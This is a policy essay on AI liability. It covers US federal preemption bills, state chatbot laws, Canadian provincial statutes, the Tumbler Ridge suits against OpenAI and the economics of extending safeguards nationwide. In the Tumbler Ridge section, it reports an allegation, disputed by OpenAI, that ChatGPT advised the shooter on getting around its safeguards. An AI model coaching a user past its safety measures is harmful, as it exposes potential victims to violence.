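Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause and introduced the result in July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Under section 9(b), in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may adopt or enforce a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. These are disclosure about catastrophic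 risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. Section 9(c) then preserves a state's power to:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate those who deploy or use AI, as long as it puts no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models
- protect minors from harm by AI systems
- set rules for the state government's own use of AI

The July bill would leave Tennessee's law in place, because a ban on training a model does not concern disclosure, audits or reports. Tennessee's is the only chatbot law that a company might be unable to satisfy by offering a stricter product nationwide.

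The word "new" in section 9(b) could cause years of litigation. It might mean obligations that states create after Congress acts, which would leave California's SB 53 in force, or obligations beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intended the second meaning. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets. But judges start with a statute's text, and the Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not displace states' traditional powers unless its purpose is clear.

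The incident-reporting area is also broader than its heading, which refers to frontier AI. The text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and gives the failure of a safety measure as an example. If a state required chatbot companies to report every failure of a crisis protocol, the rule would survive for minors. For adults, the state would have to rely on the exception for deployers, and a company that both trains and offers its chatbot, as OpenAI does, could argue that it is a developer.

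Section 9 could also leave a gap in enforcement, because it has no delayed start while large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rule that day, but the federal duty would not begin until 1 March 2028. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute raised this problem while praising the bill in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In the same document, Bullock now called the bill by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption clause in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

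On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that turned section 9(b) into "floor preemption". The federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in place. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide which law protects people more.

### The Raines' suit and Illinois's audit

The choice between a federal ceiling and a federal floor would greatly affect the Raines' claims and the yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315. The ceiling column is based on the assumption that "new" means what the sponsors intended.

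| Claim or rule | Ceiling (July text) | Floor (November outline) |
|---|---|---|
| The Raines' negligence and product liability claims | Survive | Survive |
| A user's right to sue under California's chatbot law | Survives for minors, probably for adults | Survives |
| Illinois's audit, for a developer that must also have a federal audit | Overridden | Survives if it protects people more than the federal audit |
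| Illinois's audit, for a developer too small for the federal audit | Overridden, with no audit in its place | Survives |
| A negligence claim against a federally licensed auditor after a catastrophe | Section 5 bars it | Section 5 bars it, unless the rewrite drops the immunity |

The two laws measure a company's size differently. Illinois uses yearly revenue above $500 million, while the federal audit would apply to a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Illinois would therefore require an audit of a developer that earns $600 million a year, spends $300 million a year on AI development, and has trained a model above the computing threshold. The federal act would not require one because the developer's three-year spending is only $900 million, so under the ceiling no government could make the company hire an auditor.

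The federal act would require more of the largest developers than Illinois does. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a federally licensed auditor to report on it at least every six months. Illinois's yearly audit might then add little, even if the act set only a minimum that states could exceed.

Neither version would affect the Raines' main claims. Negligence and product liability are general laws, which section 9(c) preserves. Their suit also falls outside the three areas, because the bill, like SB 53, counts a danger as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. California's AB 316 falls outside them too, because it stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy but does not require disclosures, audits or reports.

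A suit over a much larger disaster would be more vulnerable to preemption. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, their families might claim that the developer should have warned the public. The Supreme Court has held in some cases that a "requirement" in a preemption clause includes duties that juries enforce through damages. The developer could therefore argue that the suit would impose a new disclosure requirement about catastrophic risk. The families would probably defeat this argument, since tort law does not target AI developers.

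A state-law claim can fail even when the federal statute contains an exception for such claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a missing airbag although the federal car safety statute expressly preserved common-law claims. Federal regulators had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices, and the Court held that a jury could not take that choice away. An AI developer could make the same argument if federal officials deliberately left a safety decision to companies.

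Section 5 is the only part of the bill that abolishes common-law claims outright. It makes licensed auditors immune from federal and state claims over catastrophes they failed to foresee. Families could sue an auditor only in federal court and only for death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost property in an AI-caused blackout could sue the developer but not the auditor that had passed the model. This immunity removes one reason for auditors to be careful, though the government could still revoke a careless auditor's licence.

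### Bills on who pays

In September 2026, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a more ambitious bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block a model's release. The senators had published no text.

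"Duty of care" is a term from negligence law, but a federal duty of care does not automatically let victims sue under federal law. Courts seldom infer a right to sue that Congress did not write. Without that right, the bill's effect on victims would depend on how much state law it overrides. If it displaced only state AI statutes, victims could cite a breach of the federal duty as evidence in an ordinary state negligence suit. If it also displaced common-law claims, the government could punish a careless developer, but the people harmed could be left without compensation.

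A 2025 Senate bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers and deployers under federal law, according to Faegre Drinker's *California Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and More Developments* (2025). For claims under that law, the bill would settle nationwide whether a chatbot is a product, a question state courts might otherwise take decades to resolve.

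### Deterrence and provocation

States kept legislating throughout. Justine Gluck, policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum, told the Associated Press that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois's frontier bill passed almost unanimously. Obernolte and Trahan proposed on 4 June to federalise it, but Governor Pritzker still signed it a month later.

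The chatbot laws are a poor test of whether the federal threat deterred states, because it did not clearly apply to them. The White House had promised to leave child protection alone, and most of these laws have rules for minors. That makes them weaker evidence against deterrence, even though 13 of the 18 in the earlier table date from 2026 and Republicans control the government in five of the states that passed them (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Tennessee).

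The laws the administration objected to are a better test of whether federal pressure deterred states. After the order, Colorado repealed its act, no other state passed one like it, and no Republican-controlled state enacted a frontier-model law. These results are consistent with deterrence, but also with the trend before the order. Governors in Virginia and Connecticut had already stopped broad bills, and no Republican-controlled state had passed a frontier-model law by December 2025.

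A hazard model could help test whether the order's broadband funding condition deterred state laws. The order reached every state in the same month, but states differ in how much non-deployment money they stood to lose. If the threat worked, the states with the most at stake should have passed fewer laws on the targeted subjects in 2026 than their earlier record predicts. State preemption made the cities in Shipan and Volden's study far less likely to restrict smoking, but those cities faced actual statutes, while the states have so far faced mostly threats.

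Federal threats can also provoke defiance. Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen, the frontier bill's sponsor, answered Trump's threats with "we're pretty independent", though her bill followed California's and New York's laws and would probably have existed without his order. Federal plans also give states a practical reason to act early, because Congress borrows from laws already in force. The FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds signs of a growing consensus among the states on published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

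On this evidence, the order probably had little effect on how many AI laws states passed. It may have had more effect on what the laws covered, since its promise to spare child protection gave legislators, especially Republicans, a safe topic. Lawsuits by bereaved parents also pushed legislators toward child protection, so the size of the order's effect on the laws' subjects is very uncertain.

### After January 2027

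Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the old Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill had little prospect of a vote before then, since none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The new Democratic majority in the House makes a broad ceiling much less likely. The House Democrats' commission on AI had criticised the June draft as inadequate, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports, and Democratic leaders will now decide which bills the House considers. Trahan moved to supporting a floor two weeks after the election. Trump, who remains president until January 2029 and has asked for a light national standard, could veto a floor, and Congress would need two-thirds of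 both chambers to override him.

A compromise is still possible on frontier models, because few companies are involved and OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed a state law that includes audits. It would be harder on chatbots, where neither party has shown much interest in overriding state rules that protect children. Democrats might also accept a narrow federal ceiling on audit and reporting rules in exchange for strong federal enforcement, which is roughly what the July bill offered.

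The executive branch can keep joining companies' suits through the task force and can still hold back broadband money through the Commerce Department without the House's approval. House Democrats can investigate but cannot stop either action without the Senate and the president. Most state legislatures will finish their 2027 sessions by early summer. A sponsor deciding in January whether to introduce a liability bill therefore has more reason to worry about a First Amendment suit than about a federal statute.

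## How liability rules spread among Canadian provinces

Canada has no equivalent of Executive Order 14365, and at least one province wants more federal regulation of AI. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the B.C. government (2026) asked for Canada-wide standards for AI companies, with clear thresholds for reporting credible risks. Provinces copy one another's laws, as US states do, and the laws they have copied most closely include several on who pays for harm.

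### Which provinces lead

Researchers know less about how laws spread among provinces than among states. *Provincial Policy Laboratories*, a collection of case studies, notes how little academic work exists on the subject. There are only ten provinces, so a study of a single law can cover at most ten adoptions, about as few as in the earliest state studies that Mallinson and Jansa distrust.

*The Diffusion of Legislation among the Canadian Provinces* (Poel, 1976) was the first statistical study. It recorded when each province adopted 25 policies, and found that in many cases the statutes were nearly identical. No province led on every policy, and provinces with similar adoption records were not always neighbours. *Policy Diffusion in the Canadian Electoral Process* (Neufeld, 1986) describes the groups that Poel found: Ontario with British Columbia, Prince Edward Island and Nova Scotia; Quebec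 with New Brunswick and Newfoundland; and Manitoba with Alberta. Saskatchewan, which had a long history of social-democratic government, was in no group.

Poel also checked whether adoptions followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If adopters persuade others, adoptions should start slowly, speed up as more provinces act, and tail off when few are left. Only three of the 25 policies came close to this pattern, but that is weak evidence against influence because ten provinces give too few points to judge a curve's shape. In his regressions, models that combined a province's wealth with how unequally it drew its electoral districts were statistically significant, but Poel admits that with ten cases he soon lacked the data to add more variables.

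Laws against mailing people credit cards they had not asked for spread quickly through most provinces. Poel called them a fad because they cost governments nothing, pleased some people and angered hardly anyone. The US bans on legal personhood for AI look much the same.

Lutz (1989), in *Emulation and Policy Adoptions in the Canadian Provinces*, found that several provinces acted as regional leaders, much as some US states do, and that the leaders varied with the type of policy. Neufeld, by contrast, found no regional pattern when he tracked ten features of election law from 1970 and surveyed the country's chief electoral officers. Innovations did not spread from large provinces to small ones or between neighbours. Election law may be a special case, because governing parties have a direct stake in it.

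*Diffusion of Victim Compensation in Canada* (Doerner and Silverman, 1981) is the study closest to liability. It covers provincial schemes that use public funds to pay people injured by violent crime. Doerner and Silverman found that the provinces' statutes had substantially the same rules on who was covered, how to claim, and the conditions for payment. Provinces where fewer people lived mainly on government transfers adopted these statutes sooner. Crime rates and police numbers mattered least, which suggests that legislators were not simply responding to local need.

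Later researchers have mostly used case studies. An exception is *Racing to the Middle*, a statistical study of provincial minimum wages from 1969 to 2000. It found that provinces used each other as benchmarks and drifted towards the middle instead of undercutting one another. If damages rules followed the same pattern, a province would be more likely to move towards the Canadian norm than to weaken its law to attract AI companies, but nobody has tested this.

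Brie, Huo and Alcantara (2024), in *Measuring Policy Diffusion in Federal Systems*, compared the texts of the cannabis laws that every province had to write on a short deadline when the federal government decided to legalise the drug. They found few exact matches using plagiarism software, but a good deal in common using a looser measure of similar vocabulary. Provinces seem largely to have adapted their own alcohol and tobacco laws, which already resembled one another, so the shared vocabulary needn't come from copying a neighbour.

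### Tobacco, opioids and intimate images

Three statutes show how quickly provinces can copy a liability rule. The table gives the year each province passed its first lasting version.

| Province | Tobacco cost recovery | Opioid cost recovery | Civil claim over intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | 2000 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 2001 | 2019 | 2018 |
| Nova Scotia | 2005 | 2020 | 2017 |
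| Manitoba | 2006 | By 2024 | 2015 |
| New Brunswick | 2006 | By 2024 | 2022 |
| Saskatchewan | 2007 | By 2024 | 2018 |
| Alberta | 2009 | 2019 | 2017 |
| Ontario | 2009 | 2019 | None |
| Prince Edward Island | 2009 | By 2024 | 2020 |
| Quebec | 2009 | 2023 | 2024 |

British Columbia was the first province to pass both cost-recovery acts but the eighth to legislate on intimate images, where Manitoba was first. This is consistent with Lutz's finding that leaders vary with the type of policy. Region explains little, since Newfoundland and Labrador, at the opposite end of the country, was the first to copy British Columbia's tobacco act.

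Provinces pay for most medical care, so smoking costs them money. Under ordinary negligence law, a province would have had to prove what each smoker would have done if a company had given honest warnings. British Columbia's tobacco act instead gives the government its own claim for the cost of care across the whole population. The government must prove that a company breached a duty to people in the province, that smoking can cause a disease, and that cigarettes were on sale there during the breach. The court presumes that the breach led people to smoke and that smoking made them ill, unless the company proves otherwise. Each company pays according to its market share. If the province had spent C$1 billion on these diseases and a company had 30% of the market, the company would owe C$300 million, less any part it proved its breach did not cause. The act also applies to conduct that predates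 it.

The companies challenged both versions of British Columbia's law. A judge struck down the 1997 act because it reached too far outside the province, and in 2003 struck down the 2000 version on much the same ground. An appeal court restored the 2000 version in 2004, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld it unanimously in September 2005.

The dates suggest that the ruling mattered. From 2001 to 2004 there were 33 province-years in which a province could have passed its first tobacco act, and one province did (3%). From 2005 to 2009 there were 28 such province-years, and eight provinces passed acts (29%), starting with Nova Scotia about ten weeks after the ruling. Legislators now knew that the statute would survive in court, but not whether it would bring in money. A C$32.5 billion settlement with three tobacco companies took effect in 2025, sixteen years after the last province passed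 its act.

A favourable ruling isn't always necessary, however. Stevenson's *The Policy Diffusion of Civil Asset Forfeiture in Canada* (2022) covers laws that let provinces sue to seize the proceeds of unlawful activity. Eight provinces have enacted one since 2001, seven of them before the Supreme Court upheld Ontario's in 2009. The difference may be that no judge had struck down a forfeiture act when the other provinces were deciding whether to copy it.

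The opioid acts reuse the tobacco design against drug companies, and they spread faster. Alberta, Ontario, and Newfoundland and Labrador each passed one the year after British Columbia. The Supreme Court's 2005 ruling had already settled that the basic design was constitutional. Its opioid ruling came in November 2024, too late to explain the faster spread, and concerned one new section, which lets British Columbia bring a class action on behalf of other Canadian governments. The companies argued that one province could not legislate about another's rights. The majority upheld the section, partly because any government can opt out.

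The rules probably spread quickly in large part because the provinces were suing the same companies. A tobacco or drug company that settles wants to settle with every province at once, and a province without a statute would enter those talks with a weaker claim than its neighbours. Copying also takes less work when the evidence and expert witnesses are the same, and several provinces hired the same group of law firms for their tobacco suits. I expect provinces to have the same incentive with AI, because a handful of companies supply all of them.

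Intimate-image laws show what a model act can add to existing provincial laws. They let people sue anyone who shares a nude or sexual image of them without consent. By 2020, six provinces had passed different versions. In 2021 the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, the counterpart of the US Uniform Law Commission, published a model act that drew on them. Under the act, victims can bring a quick claim without proving intent, mainly to have the image taken down, or a slower claim for full damages. The act also covers altered images, including deepfakes.

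New Brunswick and British Columbia then passed acts that follow the model in both respects, while Quebec's 2024 law has its own design. Provinces without such a law adopted one at a rate of about 13% a year in the years up to 2021, and about 33% a year in the three years afterwards. But the second figure rests on three adoptions, one of which didn't use the model. The model's effect on content is much clearer than its effect on speed. Ontario has no statute, though a judge there recognised a similar claim in 2018.

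These laws mainly target the person who shares the image. Minnesota's law, by contrast, targets the company whose software makes it.

### What an injured person can use now

As of early December 2026, no province appears to have passed a general statute on liability for harm caused by AI. Claimants rely on older law, which in the nine common-law provinces usually means negligence.

In the leading Canadian decision on chatbots, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt only about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he had reasonably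 relied on its answer. Air Canada pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another.

Tribunal decisions don't bind courts. The reasoning is also easiest to apply when a company's own customer relied on a false statement and lost money. It offers little help to someone attacked by a chatbot user.

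*Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), a case about breast implants, is the more useful precedent for a user injured as Adam Raine was. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a manufacturer must warn people about dangers it discovers after the sale. To prove that a warning would have made a difference, the plaintiff need only show that she herself would have heeded it, even if a reasonable person would not have. A bereaved family could argue that a specific warning would have led them to take the app away. They would still have to prove that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger.

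New Brunswick is an exception to the general rule that claimants must prove carelessness. Since 1978, a statute there has made suppliers liable for consumer products that are unreasonably dangerous because of a defect, even to people who didn't buy them. Most provinces have not copied it. The statute covers tangible goods, so it probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot.

Quebec's Civil Code is more promising. Article 1468 makes the manufacturer of a movable thing liable to third parties for a safety defect, and article 1469 defines the defect as a lack of the safety that people are normally entitled to expect, including through the absence of adequate warnings. The claimant does not have to prove fault. Under article 1473 the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the victim knew of the defect or could have foreseen the injury, or that nobody could have discovered the defect given the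 state of knowledge at the time. The last defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often learn what a model does only after releasing it. Quebec's Court of Appeal relied on these articles in 2019 when it upheld most of a multibillion-dollar award to smokers.

Quebec courts would first have to decide whether a chatbot is a "movable thing", a question similar to the American dispute over whether it is a product or a service. Another possible basis for liability is Article 1465, which holds the person who has custody of a thing responsible for harm from its "autonomous act" unless they prove they were not at fault. The drafters had runaway machinery in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would extend the article to an AI agent.

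Quebec also regulates automated decisions. Since September 2023, Law 25, a 2021 privacy reform, has required businesses to tell people when they make a decision about them solely by automated processing of their personal information. On request, the business must give the reasons and main factors, and let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. A loan applicant has these rights if a bank's software rejects the application with nobody involved, but may have none of them if a clerk looks at the software's score and then rejects it. Colorado's replacement act is broader on this point because it covers software that materially influences a decision.

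Quebec offers stronger remedies than Colorado, whose act gives rejected applicants no right to sue under it. In Quebec, someone injured by an intentional or grossly careless breach can claim punitive damages of at least C$1,000 on top of compensation. No other province has enacted an equivalent for private businesses.

### What OpenAI is alleged to have known

The Tumbler Ridge school shooting is the first large test of how Canadian victims of AI-related harm are compensated, and the main cases are in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI closed the shooter's first account in June 2025 over what she had written about gun violence. Staff debated whether to call the police, but the company did not. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's allegation that staff recommended telling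 the police and OpenAI's leadership overruled them. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted law enforcement.

The plaintiffs also blame what the chatbot told the shooter. Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that her use fell by over 90% after she complained that newer versions were too cautious. These figures don't rebut the allegation about the police. The refusals might even help the plaintiffs, since they suggest that the system kept recognising dangerous requests.

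The mother of a 12-year-old victim who was still in hospital filed the first suit against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026 (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). Later plaintiffs sued in the federal court in San Francisco. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a briefing that compares the court filings, counts seven family suits in April and thirty more on 2 September. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed the September suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

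The province and the local school board filed the 38th suit on 21 September. They want OpenAI to pay for policing, health care, counselling, replacement staff, and the demolition and rebuilding of the school, but have not specified an amount. Their complaint makes eight claims under California law. Sharma's briefing found that the headings match, in order, the first eight claims in a suit that the family of the murdered education assistant had filed in April. The province had copied its legal theory from the family's suit. Pleadings can evidently spread faster than statutes because no legislature has to vote on them.

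### Why a province would plead California law

British Columbia invented the tobacco and opioid acts, but its filing relies on the common law of another country, partly because the province has no such act for AI. In March 2024 its government introduced a bill to extend the tobacco approach to harmful products and services generally, which might have covered chatbots. Business groups objected, and the government shelved the bill the next month after Meta, TikTok, Snap and X agreed to talks on online safety. A narrower statute lets the province recover the cost of treating someone whom a wrongdoer injured, but not the cost of a new school.

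California law also gives plaintiffs a better starting point on the central question of whether a company must warn the police about a dangerous user. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Canadian courts are more reluctant to hold people liable for failing to act. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunken guest injured on the drive home. But the Court said such duties could arise where the defendant created or controlled the risk, or ran a business that carries responsibilities to the public. A Canadian court could probably fit OpenAI into one of those categories, but doing so would set a new precedent.

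Extending *Tarasoff* to an AI company would also be new. OpenAI replies that it has no duty like that of a therapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". This argument is serious because the scenarios that led to the ban may not have named anyone. There is also a practical objection, since a company required to report every violent conversation would report many novelists and frightened teenagers to the police. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI's own reviewers had already singled out this user, so the duty they ask for could be narrow.

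Suing in California has other advantages. OpenAI's staff and documents are there, US courts let plaintiffs demand more evidence before trial than Canadian courts do, and a California judgment can be enforced against a California company without going to a second court. Altman's apology may also count for more there. A 2006 British Columbia statute, which most provinces have copied, bars using an apology to prove fault, while US federal courts have no such general rule. The higher damages that attract the families matter less to the province, which is seeking to recover only its own spending.

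That spending may be the weakest part of the province's case. Courts in the United States have often refused to let governments recover the cost of ordinary public services from a wrongdoer unless a statute allows it. In 1986, a California appeals court rejected a county's attempt to make antinuclear protesters pay for policing them. The complaint describes the province's costs as "extraordinary, non-recurring", wording that Sharma's briefing interprets as an advance reply to this objection. The tobacco and opioid acts solve the problem by expressly giving the government a claim. Lee (2026), a lawyer writing before the filing, also describes the obstacles as real and the legal theory as new in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*.

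British Columbia could still legislate. It sued the opioid companies in August 2018 and passed its opioid act two months later. A similar act for AI would need a different design. Presumptions about a whole population suit a harm like addiction, where nobody can say which company made which patient ill, but they would be of little help in a case about a single shooting with known victims. A California judge would also have to decide that British Columbia's law governed the claim before applying the new act.

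### Where the cases stand

In September, OpenAI asked the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. The plaintiffs have filed their replies. OpenAI has since asked her to dismiss the cases on the merits, relying on the *Tarasoff* argument and the First Amendment claim its lawyers raised in November. As of 7 December 2026, she had not ruled on either set of motions, so no court had decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

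On 3 December she refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed, and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and most of their briefs publicly on 8 December, while the parties negotiate over the complete logs. This could help other governments, because legislators will be able to read much of the record even if OpenAI settles later. The settlement in *Garcia* left them little to learn from.

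If OpenAI gets the cases moved from California to British Columbia, a judge there would probably apply the province's own law and would have to decide whether an AI company must warn the police. An appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada could then settle the question for all nine common-law provinces. OpenAI would face lower damages in each case but a greater risk of a single national precedent. If the cases stay in California, Canada's top courts may wait years for another chance to decide the question.

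### Bill C-34 and provincial liability

The federal government's first attempt to regulate AI failed. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in June 2022, would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and left officials to define most of the details. It set fines but gave injured people no right to sue. Critics complained that it was vague and that the government had consulted too few people. The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, ending all unfinished government bills.

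Bill C-34, the online safety bill of June 2026, is the successor most relevant to chatbots. It would set age restrictions for social media and regulate the companies behind AI chatbots. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* describes measures to reduce harmful content from chatbots and a requirement for crisis protocols covering self-harm, suicide and violence. Those protocols resemble the ones in US state laws, but a government responding to the same deaths could easily have developed them independently.

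The bill as introduced would not require companies to report violent content to the police, a duty British Columbia had asked for. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, said the federal minister had told her that guidelines would cover reporting, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She still wanted the bill passed quickly.

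Federal duties of this kind would probably leave provincial liability rules in place. Federal law prevails in Canada only where a person cannot obey both laws or where the provincial law frustrates Parliament's purpose, and courts are reluctant to find either. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada let Saskatchewan ban tobacco displays in shops open to minors, although a federal act allowed displays, because a shopkeeper could obey both laws by hiding the cigarettes. By default, a federal rule in Canada works much like a floor. Parliament also has no general power over private injury claims, so it would struggle to enact the kind of ceiling that some in Congress have proposed.

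A federal duty could even strengthen a negligence claim. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that breaching a statute does not by itself make someone liable, but that a judge may treat the breach as evidence of carelessness. In 1999 it held that a railway that had met federal safety standards could still be negligent. If C-34 became law and a chatbot company ignored its own crisis protocol, a family in Ontario could cite the breach. A company that had fully followed its protocol would have a good argument but no immunity. The reporting guidelines might also help victims by giving judges an official standard to start from when deciding whether a careful company would have called the police.

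## When developers apply one state's rules everywhere

A California statute can benefit people in other states even though it gives them no rights. If a company builds a crisis protocol for its Californian users and leaves it on for everyone, a teenager in Ohio gets the same protection regardless of Ohio law. Scholars of regulation call this kind of de facto uniformity the California effect. But a company can also turn on a safeguard only where the law requires it, as many websites have done with privacy rights.

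### Vogel's cars and Bradford's conditions

The political scientist David Vogel popularised the term "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, which discusses California's car emission standards. The usual explanation for why those standards spread beyond the state is that one production line costs carmakers less than two. Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* that Vogel did not claim this. Vogel argued that companies already subject to a strict standard in one place lobbied for similar rules elsewhere, which changed the politics there. This matters for AI because a company can support similar laws in other states without having extended its own safeguards there.

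The cost argument owes more to the law professor Anu Bradford, whose article *The Brussels Effect* (2012) explained how European Union rules become global business practice. By Frankenreiter's summary, she gives five conditions:

- The market is large enough that companies won't abandon it.
- The government has the capacity to write and enforce rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
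- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies can't cheaply split their product or conduct by place, which Bradford calls nondivisibility.

California meets the first four conditions reasonably well. It has about 12% of the US population, an active attorney general and stricter AI laws than most states, and hardly anyone will move to another state to get a different chatbot. Whether it meets the fifth depends on the safeguard. A company that sells online can usually estimate a user's location from an internet address or a billing record, so it may be able to offer different versions in different states much more cheaply than a carmaker can.

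### A rule for deciding

A company that has designed a safeguard for strict states has already paid for the design. Extending the safeguard nationwide costs it whatever revenue the safeguard loses in the other states. Keeping it local means maintaining a separate version and facing claims when the company mistakes a user in a strict state for someone who lives elsewhere. The company saves money by extending the safeguard if

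$$s \times R < V + M$$

Here $s$ is the share of revenue that the safeguard costs, $R$ is yearly revenue outside the strict states, $V$ is the yearly cost of a separate version, and $M$ is the expected yearly liability from placing users in the wrong state.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year in the United States, 12% of it in strict states, so $R$ is $880 million. A separate version costs $8 million. The company has 5 million users in strict states and misplaces 1% of them, or 50,000 people. If 1% of those people each claim $1,000, $M$ is $500,000 and the right side of the formula is $8.5 million.

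Extending a safeguard to everyone would cost the company $4.4 million outside the strict states if the safeguard takes 0.5% of revenue, and $44 million if it takes 5%. The company would extend the first safeguard and limit the second to the strict states. The break-even point is just under 1% of revenue.

A private right of action can reverse the second result. If a class action recovered $1,000 for each of the 50,000 misplaced users, $M$ would be $50 million and the right side would be $58 million. Even the expensive safeguard would then be cheaper to apply everywhere. A state that lets injured people sue for a fixed sum may therefore influence companies' conduct in other states more than one that leaves enforcement to a busy attorney general.

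New laws elsewhere also change the calculation by reducing $R$. With the original $8.5 million, a safeguard costing 1% of revenue becomes worth extending when strict states' share of revenue rises from 12% to 15%. One costing 5% is not worth extending until their share reaches 83%. A few more state laws could make a cheap safeguard universal, while an expensive one would need laws almost everywhere.

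A company's third option is to withdraw its product from the strict states. Complying with the 5% safeguard only in those states would cost the company $14.5 million, made up of $6 million in lost revenue there and $8.5 million for running two versions. It would stay if its profit in those states before these costs were $24 million, but would do better to withdraw if that profit were $12 million.

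The formula leaves out two reasons to extend a safeguard. First, negligence and product liability apply in every state, so a safeguard that prevents injuries also prevents lawsuits in states without an AI statute. Second, withholding it may be risky. If a company protects Californians but not Ohioans, a lawyer for an injured Ohioan can use the California version as evidence that a safer design was feasible, which plaintiffs in many states have to prove.

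The second reason is reputation. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that consumers criticised Nestlé for applying lower standards in some developing countries, and that employees of technology companies have organised protests against their employers. I don't think a chatbot company could comfortably explain why it shows a suicidal 15-year-old a crisis line in Oregon but not in Ohio.

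### Which AI safeguards split easily

The central test in Siegmann and Anderljung's analysis of the EU's proposed AI Act also applies to states. They ask how early in production a company would have to "fork" its product into two versions. Forking early, such as by training a second model on different data, loses economies of scale, while forking late may require only a software setting. Tesla, for example, reduced its Autopilot functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

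The table applies this test to the safeguards in current state laws. The last two columns are estimates because few companies publish what their safeguards cost.

| Safeguard | Where a company could split it | Cost of extending it | Likely practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to how a model is trained | Early: it needs a second model | Depends on the change | One version everywhere, or withdrawal |
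| Safety frameworks and audits | Hardly at all: they cover the company's own procedures | Almost nothing | Everywhere |
| Crisis protocols | Late: by user location | Small | Everywhere, because missing one user could lead to a death |
| Age checks and limits for minors | Late: by user location | Potentially large, if adults refuse checks or teenagers leave | Often local, unless lawsuits or publicity push the other way |
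| Notices and reminders | Late: a line of text in the interface | Small | Either |

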